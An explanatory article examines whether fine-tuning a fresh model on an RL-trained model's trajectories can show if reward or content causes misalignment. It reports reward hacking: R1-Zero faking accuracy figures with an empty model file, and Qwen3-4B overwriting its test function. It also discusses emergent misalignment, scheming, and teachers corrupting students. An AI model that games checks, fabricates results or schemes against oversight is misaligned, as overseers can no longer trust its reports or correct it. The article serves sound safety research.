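# Fine-Tuning on an RL-Trained Model's Outputs as a Test of Whether Reinforcement Learning Causes Misalignment

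## The question and the terms it needs

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of these models also cheat, for instance by faking results or altering the code that grades them, and researchers want to know whether RL causes this. One test is to train a second model to imitate the first model's outputs, without any reward, and see whether the second model also cheats.

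Two DeepSeek models illustrate the puzzle. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave thirteen models multi-step data and programming tasks in an isolated computer environment where they could take shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took one in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek built from the same underlying model using RL, did so in 13.9%, and its rate was higher in all four families of tasks. In one episode, R1-Zero had to train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted plausible but made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

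The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of RL, because V3 is a sibling of R1-Zero rather than its starting point, and V3 had some RL of its own after an earlier round of imitation training. Thaman calls the comparison observational, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, rates it as "suggestive evidence". *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post, comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. It describes RL runs that rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for solving LeetCode programming problems. The model could overwrite the function that tested its solutions. Nobody trained or prompted it to, yet it was doing this in every observed run within about 80 to 100 training steps.

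When a model cheats after RL, the reward may not be the cause, because RL changes two things at once. It changes the texts the model trains on, because the model now learns from its own attempts, and it changes how the model trains on them, because the score determines which attempts training strengthens. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 512 of its own answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. If even a small share of these show cheating, the model has trained on many examples of it, and perhaps any method of training on the same answers would have taught it the same habit.

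### Terms

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text from a very large collection. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for both V3 and R1-Zero, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as a web page might.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to predict given texts token by token. For example, a developer who wants a customer-service assistant can fine-tune a base model on a few thousand good replies to customers. The training doesn't score these replies, so the model learns any errors in them as readily as the rest.

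In RL with a checkable reward, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training R1-Zero with such rewards. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the rest less likely. The RL objective, which such training raises, is the expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

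From here on, a "reasoner" is a language model trained by RL to reason at length before it answers, such as R1-Zero. During RL training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A trajectory, or rollout, is everything a model writes and does on one task, including its visible reasoning and tool use. In the episode of the empty model file, the trajectory includes the command that opened the checking script, the remark about time constraints, and the false figures at the end.

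Distillation is SFT of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually, the student is a small model that learns from a large model's worked solutions. In same-base distillation, the student starts from the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) that the teacher had before RL.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. DeepSeek saw this when it used a learned reward, a second model that rated answers for helpfulness. The ratings kept rising while the trained model's results on programming problems fell. The term also covers the same behavior at test time, when the model is not being trained, which is what Thaman measured. A rate of 13.9% therefore reflects habits that a model had when training ended, regardless of what caused them.

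Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour on unrelated prompts after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the resulting model listed robbing a bank first. They produced the effect both by SFT on bad answers and by RL with a grader that rewarded bad answers, so finding it in a model does not show which kind of training caused it. Reward hacking can be the narrow behaviour that causes it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that learning to reward hack during RL in an open-source environment raised misalignment on separate tests, independently replicating an earlier finding.

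### The three-model design

The usual way to find out which part of a procedure causes an effect is an ablation, which means rerunning the procedure without one part and comparing the results. DeepSeek did this with a reward it had added to keep a model's reasoning in one language. The reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming scores, while without it the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. Since everything else was equal, the reward accounts for the difference.

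The right ablation for the cheating reasoner keeps the texts but removes the reward, which is what fine-tuning on trajectories is meant to do.

1. Take a starting model and train a copy of it by RL, in an environment where the copy comes to reward hack or misbehave in some other measurable way.
2. Collect trajectories from the RL-trained copy.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on those trajectories by SFT. This is same-base distillation, with the RL-trained model as teacher.
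4. Run the same misalignment tests on all three models.

| Model | Trained on the RL trajectories | Optimized for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | No |
| RL-trained model (teacher) | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model (student) | Yes | No |

The table lacks a fourth model, one optimized for reward but never trained on the trajectories. Such a model cannot exist, because RL works by training a model on whatever it writes. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the student.

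*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that distilling the results of an RL run back into its own base model takes very little compute compared with the run itself. This makes the design practical, because researchers can repeat the distillation many times, leave out a different portion of the trajectories each time, and see which behaviours change. The post suggests using this method right away for a quick and rough study of how reward hacking generalizes. Similar comparisons already exist for skills. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with RL-trained and distilled versions of it, though their teacher was DeepSeek-R1 rather than one of the RL-trained versions.

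Suppose someone runs the experiment on the LeetCode case. The starting model leaves the test function alone, the RL-trained model overwrites it, and the student is fine-tuned on thousands of trajectories that show the overwriting. If the student then overwrites the function too, what the trajectories show was enough to produce the tendency, because the student received nothing else. This is the content explanation. If the student leaves the function alone, something missing from the trajectories must have mattered, and the obvious candidate is optimization for reward. This is the pressure explanation, in which the tendency requires that optimization and can't be learned from trajectories alone.

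The hypothesis at issue is that if the student model inherits the misalignment, this suggests that the content of the trajectories caused it, and if the student doesn't, this suggests that the pressure of RL training did. Both inferences are open to objection. For example, a student that learned very little from the trajectories would also look honest.

### Why it matters for scheming

Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave well, is a more serious worry than a few faked accuracy figures. A scheming model would pass many ordinary tests, so it helps to know in advance which kind of training produces one. Redwood Research considers a case in which developers can only get a sufficiently capable model by training it in RL environments where it reward hacks a great deal, and this habit generalizes into scheming.

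If the content of the outputs is enough to cause misalignment, developers can inspect and change the text responsible. They could do some of this during RL, but Redwood Research gives two reasons why it is easier afterwards. First, trajectories that contain a partial hack may make up a large share of an RL run and still teach the model something useful, so discarding them would lose useful training data. Second, RL puts optimization pressure on any filter used during training, which favors hacks that the filter misses. After RL, developers can have the model produce trajectories on tasks they choose, remove the ones that look bad, and train a student on the rest. The difficulty is then detecting subtle bad behavior.

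If RL pressure is needed to produce scheming, distillation is even more promising. Developers could use RL to discover the skills, then deploy a student that learned them by imitation and never went through RL itself. A few bad trajectories that slipped past the filter would matter less, because on this explanation training on examples of hacking does not make a model inclined to hack. Redwood Research is cautious about how much distillation would achieve in practice and calls techniques of this kind mildly to moderately promising.

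Both benefits depend largely on imitation recovering the skills, which it often does. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning on solutions from an RL-trained model as a way to match RL with supervised fine-tuning alone. A student trained on 496 samples scored 54.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, against 55.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek did something similar on a much larger scale partway through building DeepSeek-R1. After a stage of RL, it sampled about 600,000 reasoning trajectories with correct answers, added about 200,000 other texts, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on all of it. The resulting model scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 74.0% for the RL-trained checkpoint that supplied the trajectories.

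Teachers from outside the student's own model family can be a worse choice. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports that fine-tuning a model on a different model's outputs often substantially degrades its abilities. The paper tentatively attributes this to the student having to reason in an unfamiliar style, and a small amount of training in the old style restored most of the lost ability.

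Imitating reasoning models became common practice with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with six smaller models, made by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 or so samples, using only SFT. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also got its reasoning by distillation, skipping the RL stages that its larger teacher went through, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many developers now fine-tune on filtered reasoning from existing models before they start any RL. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says he thinks distillation is contributing less to post-training as developers scale up RL.

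These public models are the easiest place to look for inherited misbehaviour, since anyone can download a teacher and its students and test them. However, they do not fit the three-model design, because DeepSeek trained the teacher from DeepSeek-V3-Base and the students from Qwen and Llama models. Any difference in behaviour between teacher and student may therefore come from their different starting models.

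## What imitation removes from reinforcement learning

The student in the three-model design trains on its teacher's trajectories but never receives a score. Comparing the objectives of imitation and reinforcement learning shows what the student's training leaves out.

### The two objectives

RL adjusts a model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

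Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those weights, which gives a probability to every trajectory $\tau$ it could write for a prompt. $R(\tau)$ is the reward, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, here over trajectories the model itself writes. $\pi_0$ is the starting model. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of $\log(p(\tau)/q(\tau))$ over trajectories drawn from $p$, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and some developers set it to zero. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective in this form, averaged over many prompts.

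Imitation makes a different quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{RL}}[\log\pi_\theta(\tau)]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{RL}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+H(\pi_{RL})$$

The average is now over trajectories from the teacher, $\pi_{RL}$. The loss is high when the student gives low probability to what the teacher wrote. The teacher's entropy, $H(\pi_{RL})$, measures how varied its outputs are. The entropy doesn't depend on the student's weights, so training can only reduce the first term. That term reaches zero when the student is identical to the teacher on the training prompts.

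$R$ does not appear in the second formula. If a programmer had written the same trajectories by hand, the student's training would be identical.

The RL objective has a known optimum too. For each prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $J(\theta)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when the model equals $\pi^*$. If RL reached this point and the student then copied its teacher perfectly, the two models would write the same things with the same probabilities on every training prompt. They could still differ on other prompts, and real training stops well short of perfection in both cases.

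### What the student misses and what it receives

In the LeetCode runs, Qwen3-4B trained on its own attempts at every step. A student that imitates the finished model trains only on that model's trajectories. If the student makes a mistake that the finished model never makes, it has no examples of how to continue from there, and one error can lead to another.

The student also doesn't train on the failed attempts, which RL makes less likely when others pass. On a problem that the model can't solve, the failed attempts are the honest ones, so RL pushes the model away from honest attempts as well as towards the hack. SFT has no such direct push away from honest attempts, because it makes a trajectory less likely only by making others more likely.

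Reward also determines how much each attempt changes the model. In the method behind R1-Zero, a passing attempt gets a larger update when most of its group failed. SFT weights every trajectory in the dataset equally, whether it shows a hack or an ordinary solution.

Finally, imitation ends the search for new exploits. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts and writes a group of 16 attempts per problem, as R1-Zero did. About 15% of groups will contain the exploit. Training rewards the exploit, so it becomes more common, and once it appears in 10% of attempts, about 81% of groups contain it. The model then has many more chances to find a variant that works better. A student trained by imitation can't search this way because it has no scorer to reward the variants that work.

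The student's training objective contains no reward, but the student still receives everything that RL selected into the trajectories, including the exploit, how often the teacher uses it, the tasks on which it does so, and the accompanying reasoning. If a teacher often mentions time constraints before making up a result, the student learns the excuse along with the fabrication.

### Filtered imitation as a step of RL

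SFT and RL are less distinct than their formulas make them look. Suppose a developer samples answers from the starting model, keeps those with reward 1, and fine-tunes the same model on them. This is ordinary SFT, but its first update points in the same direction as an RL update.

The direction that raises expected reward fastest, known as the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)]$$

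When $R$ is always 0 or 1, the failed attempts contribute nothing to the average on the right, which leaves

$$p\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\mid R(\tau)=1]$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Apart from the factor $p$, this is the direction of SFT on the model's own successful answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the result for any reward that is never negative. The KL penalty makes no difference at the first step, because its gradient is zero at the starting model. With many prompts, the directions match only if the developer keeps every successful answer. Keeping one per prompt gives difficult prompts more weight than RL would.

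After the first step, SFT continues on the same answers, while RL draws new ones from the updated model. A developer who samples, filters and fine-tunes again after every update is doing a simple form of RL, and one who does so every few thousand updates is doing something between SFT and RL. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training without failed examples, as methods closer to SFT do, tends to keep the model close to the source of its data, which limits its progress before it needs new samples.

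Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the methods beyond the first step by showing that SFT on filtered data raises a lower bound on the RL objective, with the filter acting as the reward. The proof rewrites expected reward as an average over the distribution the data came from and applies the inequality $x\geq 1+\log x$. The bound is loose, and it becomes looser as the model moves away from that distribution. The title therefore somewhat overstates the result, since raising a loose lower bound need not raise the reward by much.

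The result matters for anyone who filters a teacher's trajectories before fine-tuning a student on them. Developers often keep only the trajectories that passed the check used for scoring, which is called outcome filtering. DeepSeek did this when building DeepSeek-R1. A student fine-tuned on this data gets no reward during training, but its training data was selected partly using the reward.

The pressure explanation also becomes more specific. If one RL update with a 0/1 reward amounts to imitating selected samples, any special effect of RL must come from repeating the step on fresh samples, from the push against failures, or from the weighting of attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the first two in an experiment on forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions in four ways:

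| | Uses successes only | Also uses failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text from another source | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own fresh samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

SimPO trains a model to favour correct answers over incorrect ones in a fixed dataset, and GRPO is the RL method behind R1-Zero. The two methods that used the model's own samples caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed text, and including failures made little difference to forgetting. This may not hold for reward hacking, where a failed honest attempt may matter much more.

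### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) gives the objective as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{RL})$ for a teacher $\pi_{RL}$, which reverses the order of the two models in the SFT loss. A token's score is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, so unlike SFT, this method trains against the student's own mistakes.

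| Method | Who writes the training text | What sets the weight of the text |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's trajectories | Teacher | Nothing; all counts equally |
| Filtered imitation, one round | Starting model | Reward of 0 or 1 |
| Filtered imitation, many rounds | Learner, afresh each round | Reward of 0 or 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Learner, throughout | Teacher's probability relative to the learner's |
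| RL | Learner, throughout | Reward relative to other attempts |

If the teacher has reached the optimum $\pi^*$, minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is the same as maximizing $J(\theta)$, as the rewritten objective above shows, and in this respect on-policy distillation is RL. The student trains on the reward indirectly, through the teacher's probabilities, which contain it. This makes on-policy distillation a poor substitute for SFT in a test of whether reward causes misalignment.

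*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, by the blogger nrehiew, describes a small experiment in which the teacher's training method made little difference to the student. The task was to fix a bug in a function while changing nothing else. On new kinds of bug, the SFT-trained teacher rewrote far more than necessary, with an average edit score of 0.450 against 0.063 for the RL-trained teacher (lower is better). Yet their on-policy students scored 0.059 and 0.055 respectively. This is one task on a personal blog, but the result fits the view that much of RL's effect comes from training the learner on its own samples.

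The method lacks RL's open-ended search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* that on-policy distillation quickly raised scores on competition problems, but the scores then levelled off or fell. RL raised scores more slowly but continued to raise them.

### Teacher hacking

A teacher model is imperfect, and a student trained to imitate it can fit its flaws. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* calls this teacher hacking, by analogy with reward hacking. The researchers distilled a teacher from an oracle model, which represented the true distribution, and then distilled a student from the teacher, so they could compare the student with both. Teacher hacking appeared when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of teacher outputs. Generating new outputs during training largely prevented it, and the researchers identify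 data diversity as the key factor.

In the three-model design, the student usually trains on a fixed set of its teacher's outputs. If it behaves worse than the teacher, the cause may be too many passes over too little data rather than a misaligned tendency learned from the teacher.

In on-policy distillation, the student can exploit the teacher much as an RL-trained model exploits a scorer. Yu and colleagues found students that kept repeating one phrase, in one case "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so after enough repetitions the teacher also gives the next one a high probability, and a useless answer gets a nearly perfect score. On a fixed set of mathematics prompts, the share of answers with such loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after it, though nobody had deliberately rewarded repetition. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline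 On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) points out that storing the teacher's scores and reusing them to save computation also makes the teacher's errors persist throughout training.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a student's behaviour depends on the prompts in its data. A starting model faces easy tasks and hard tasks, and the program that checks its answers has a flaw. The model exploits the flaw (a hack) in 1% of its attempts at either kind of task. It succeeds honestly in 60% of its attempts at easy tasks and never at hard ones. All other attempts fail. The checker's score, called the proxy reward, is 1 for both honest successes and hacks, but the true reward is 1 only for honest successes.

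With $\beta=0.1$, the RL optimum multiplies the probability of each rewarded trajectory by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and then rescales.

| | Starting model | RL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: honest success | 60% | 98.4% |
| Easy: hack | 1% | 1.6% |
| Easy: failure | 39% | 0.003% |
| Hard: honest success | 0% | 0% |
| Hard: hack | 1% | 99.6% |
| Hard: failure | 99% | 0.4% |

On easy tasks, RL has left the ratio of hacks to honest successes unchanged at 1 to 60. Hacks become slightly more common only because failures have almost disappeared. On hard tasks, the same reward has raised the hacking rate from 1% to nearly 100%, because hacking is the only way to earn it.

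Suppose researchers sample one trajectory from the RL-trained model for each of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard tasks, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on some of those trajectories.

| Student's training data | Trajectories | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2,000 | about 1,012 |
| All tasks, filtered by proxy reward | about 1,995 | about 1,012 |
| Easy tasks only | 1,000 | about 16 |
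| All tasks, filtered by true reward | about 984 | 0 |

A student trained on the full set of the teacher's outputs that fits them well will hack on nearly all hard tasks, as the teacher does. Filtering the outputs by the proxy reward changes almost nothing, because hacks pass the proxy's check.

The student trained on easy tasks gets about 16 hacks in 1,000 trajectories. If it copies them perfectly, it hacks on 1.6% of easy tasks. The data contains no hard tasks, so the loss doesn't constrain what the student does on them. It may keep its old hacking rate of 1% or generalize in some other way. Researchers who test both models on hard tasks could then find that the teacher hacks on 99.6% of them and the student on 1%. They might conclude that hacking requires RL pressure, even though the student was never trained on the hard tasks, where its teacher almost always hacks. A smaller dataset might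 not even include hacks on easy tasks, since 100 easy trajectories have about a 19% chance of containing none.

Filtering by true reward removes every hack, but it also removes every hard task, because no trajectory on a hard task is honest. The student gets nearly the same data as the easy-only student, minus 16 hacks. If this student turns out honest, the researchers can't tell whether the missing hacks or the missing hard tasks made it so.

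The example treats easy and hard tasks as separate, but a real network uses the same weights for both, so training on one can change behaviour on the other. The experiments on demonstrations of cheating address how a trained model behaves in a similar case.

### How the two methods generalize

A student's behaviour on prompts outside its training data depends on how SFT generalizes. A popular slogan is "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) attributes to a 2025 paper that used synthetic tasks. If the slogan were true in general, it would bias the three-model test towards the conclusion that RL causes misalignment, because a student could learn its teacher's behaviour on the training prompts and still look honest on all others.

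Hou and colleagues tested the claim with a method very close to same-base distillation, though they measured skills rather than misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by RL on mathematics problems, which raised its average score on twelve general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned the original model on one correct answer per problem from the RL-trained version. The student matched its teacher in mathematics but fell behind on general reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the original model scored 9.2, the teacher 45.7 and the student 19.4.

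The comparison was uneven because RL had used eight answers per problem and the student saw only one. When Hou and colleagues gave fine-tuned models as many correct answers as RL had used, about 39,000, the models came close to the RL-trained one on general reasoning. The gap closed when they also added about 98,000 answers with wrong final results, so that the total matched too. This may be partly because larger datasets contain more of the rare solution methods, which Hou and colleagues found helped on new kinds of problem. If misaligned behaviour follows the same pattern, a student trained on a few hundred trajectories could miss a tendency that it would pick up from as many samples as the RL run used.

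Other replies also trace the slogan to details of the training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes the memorization mostly to using the same prompt wording throughout. With varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or exceeded RL on its decision-making tasks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reproduced the poor transfer from mathematics to other subjects with short training, but not with longer training. Both are consistent with SFT generalizing well under the right conditions, which an experimenter has to provide.

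RL may still have an advantage when data is limited. Swamy et al. (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find most support for an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. When judging an answer is easier than producing one, RL can first learn a simple judge and then search only among models that score well under it, which takes less data. This argument concerns how efficiently RL finds good behaviour, and a model trained on the finished model's outputs gets the results of that search without repeating it.

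### How the two methods forget

Forgetting matters here because it may make a model less honest. A student that loses some of its earlier safety training could start to misbehave without copying anything from its teacher.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL forgets much less than SFT at the same level of performance on the new task. They attribute this to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. RL trains on the model's own samples, so it tends to end at a nearby solution, while SFT moves the model towards its data, however far away that is. They prove that, with a 0/1 reward and under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to the successful model closest to the starting one in KL divergence. Across their language-model experiments, the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

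However, the SFT data came from DeepSeek-R1 in the mathematics experiment and GPT-4o in the science experiment, and both are different models from the Qwen model trained on it. A teacher trained from the same base model, and still close to it, should cause much less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues have some evidence for this from a small image classifier. When they fine-tuned it on the outputs of an RL-trained copy, the student matched its teacher on both the new task and the old one. SFT on data designed to be as close as possible to the starting model's outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. In this setting, forgetting depended on the training outputs rather than on whether training used a reward, but the network had only three layers, so the result may not hold for language models.

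Work from 2026 complicates this account. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) agrees that RL has an advantage, since replacing RL with SFT in a robotics model led to much more forgetting. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence in outputs does not fully predict what a model forgets, and that SFT did more damage to the internal circuits behind old abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models by RL on a series of recent tasks and also found severe forgetting. They argue that researchers have been measuring divergence on the wrong prompts, because staying close to the old model on the new task protects old behaviour only if the two tasks are similar. For the same reason, a student that matches its teacher closely on programming problems may still differ from it on honesty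 tests that look nothing like programming.

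## What each outcome would show, and the controls it needs

Neither inference, from a misaligned student to content or from an honest one to RL pressure, follows from the three models alone.

### If the student is misaligned

A misaligned student rules out the strict version of the pressure explanation, on which no amount of imitation can pass the tendency on.

Even if a student picks up a tendency by imitating the teacher's outputs, RL can still be where the tendency originated. In the LeetCode runs, Qwen3-4B came to overwrite the test function during RL, and without that RL a student would have had few or no such trajectories to imitate. A developer who wants an honest student can change the trajectories, but has to fix the scoring to stop RL from producing teachers that cheat.

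A result from Gemini shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* applied Gemini's usual SFT to pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The scores were very similar across safety tests, including one in which a model had to optimize a program against a timing script and could cheat. The researchers conclude that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety properties, though they warn that this may not hold for other model families or future Geminis. The SFT-only models needed no RL of their own to behave as they did, but if an RL-trained model wrote some of the SFT texts, that model's RL may still have shaped their behavior.

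A misaligned student also doesn't show how the teacher acquired its tendency. Pressure could have produced it in the teacher, and training on the finished trajectories could then have produced it in the student. The two models also train on different mixtures of text. In the invented example with easy and hard tasks, about half of the student's trajectories were hacks, whereas a teacher's early attempts may contain very few. Data with so many hacks might teach the student a habit that the teacher would not have learned by imitating its own training texts.

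### If the student is honest

An honest student is harder to interpret, because an experiment can fail to pass on a tendency for many ordinary reasons.

The student may have had too little data, as when Hou and colleagues gave their student only one answer per problem. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes students fine-tuned on number sequences from a teacher with harmful standing instructions. Its main claim is that more such data can bring out traits that are hard to detect with less of it.

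The training prompts may never bring out the behaviour, as in the invented example, where the student trained only on easy tasks. The test prompts may also fail to bring it out. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar functional structure. A student that learned to cheat on programming problems might therefore look fine in ordinary conversation.

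Filtering can produce a false negative by removing the content that the experiment is about. If researchers discard every visible hack and the student is honest, the content explanation predicts that result too. Filtering can also produce a false positive by changing which prompts remain. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the trajectories from a biased teacher, but at most 3 of 400 from either control model. The biased teacher's data then covered between 22 and 52 of the 60 prompts, while the controls' data covered all 60. The paper points out that the surviving prompts may themselves carry the trait, and checking trajectories one at a time would miss this.

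Base models also differ in how readily they pick up cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, when fine-tuned, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized a tendency to hack programming problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. If a GPT-OSS teacher cheated and its Qwen 3 student did not, the student's base model could explain the entire difference.

Some students are too weak to carry out the behaviour. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that they can fail to learn from overly complex data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* says that one model did not blackmail in a test, probably because it lacked the ability.

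Small tests can also miss a tendency by chance. A student that cheats as often as R1-Zero did, in 13.9% of cases, has about a 5% chance of showing no cheating in 20 independent test episodes. If it cheats in 3% of cases, the chance is about 54%.

### Greenblatt's arguments

In his Redwood Research post on distillation, Ryan Greenblatt asks whether distilling a scheming model into a trustworthy one would transfer the scheming. His main hope is that developers can select and filter the trajectories well enough to remove it, but he also describes several ways it could survive. The same possibilities arise in the three-model test.

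A developer who tries to remove every trajectory in which the teacher does something wrong may miss subtle cases, such as alignment research that the teacher has sabotaged. A scheming teacher might also write text designed to corrupt the student. In these cases, the content of the trajectories still causes the student's misalignment, even if nobody can identify the harmful parts.

Greenblatt thinks misalignment could pass to the student even if its training data contains no bad trajectories, because outputs carry information about the model that wrote them. A student that learns to match the teacher's exact output distribution may end up with a similar internal structure and roughly the same safety properties. The paper on unsafe agents raises the related possibility that, because distillation moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, the two models may share behaviours that never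 appear in the training text. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from outputs with no visible connection to it, would be an example.

Alternatively, the student might scheme for the same reason as its teacher, and the trajectories might matter only because they made it capable. Training a smart model that appears to perform well may consistently produce a schemer, because the training process favours networks of that kind. Greenblatt says this case might be basically hopeless to handle.

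He also hopes, more speculatively, that imitation won't pass on the misalignment. RL may produce one coherent agent with one strategy, while a student trained to predict that agent's text may predict a range of possible agents. These agents would all behave alike on the training prompts but differently elsewhere, and some would follow worse strategies that overseers could detect. Such a student might also be easier to correct, because a coherent schemer may have some control over how further training generalizes, and the predicted schemers would not necessarily have that control. However, a student that fits its teacher very closely might confidently predict the teacher's behaviour on new prompts, including its rare failures.

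The three-model test can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. A misaligned student could result from visible bad trajectories, subtle ones, a copied internal structure, or a general tendency of capable models to scheme. A second student, trained on the outputs of a well-behaved RL model with the same skills, would test the last explanation, because it should also scheme if capability is enough. Replacing the visible hacks with honest answers to the same prompts would show whether the student needed those hacks to become misaligned.

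Subtle bad trajectories are much harder to tell apart from a copied structure, because researchers who find none may have missed some. Researchers could use a student from another model family, which is less likely to reconstruct the teacher's internals. But Tang and Yen found in *Imprinting* (2026) that a teacher's attitude to risk can pass between families through correct answers to ordinary questions, so this comparison gives only suggestive evidence.

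Greenblatt suggests another approach, which is to question the student during training. If subtle trajectories are the only source of the problem, the student probably goes through a stage where it understands that a trajectory is harmful but is not yet misaligned enough to lie about it. Its answers could lead researchers to particular trajectories for people to check.

If the student looks honest, researchers can sample it many times on each unfamiliar prompt. A student that predicts a range of agents should occasionally misbehave in unrelated ways, whereas a coherent teacher should fail more consistently. None of these comparisons would expose a scheming model that behaves well whenever it might be under test.

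### Damage from the fine-tuning itself

Fine-tuning on another model's outputs can change a student in ways that have nothing to do with the teacher's goals. Besides causing the loss of ability and forgetting described earlier, it can change how the student represents text unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and RL models of similar accuracy by measuring how closely their representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs matched the starting model's. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, where values close to 1 mean little change.

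Such damage can look like misalignment. If a student edits a test file that the user told it not to edit, it may have learned to cheat, or it may have become worse at following instructions. A student that falsely reports success may be deceptive, or it may have lost the habit of checking its work. If it complies with harmful requests, it may simply have forgotten its safety training.

The damage can also hide misalignment. A multi-step hack requires sustained reasoning, and a student reasons less well when it has to use an unfamiliar style. A student that refuses more requests has fewer opportunities to misbehave, and one that writes less reasoning gives a monitor less to read.

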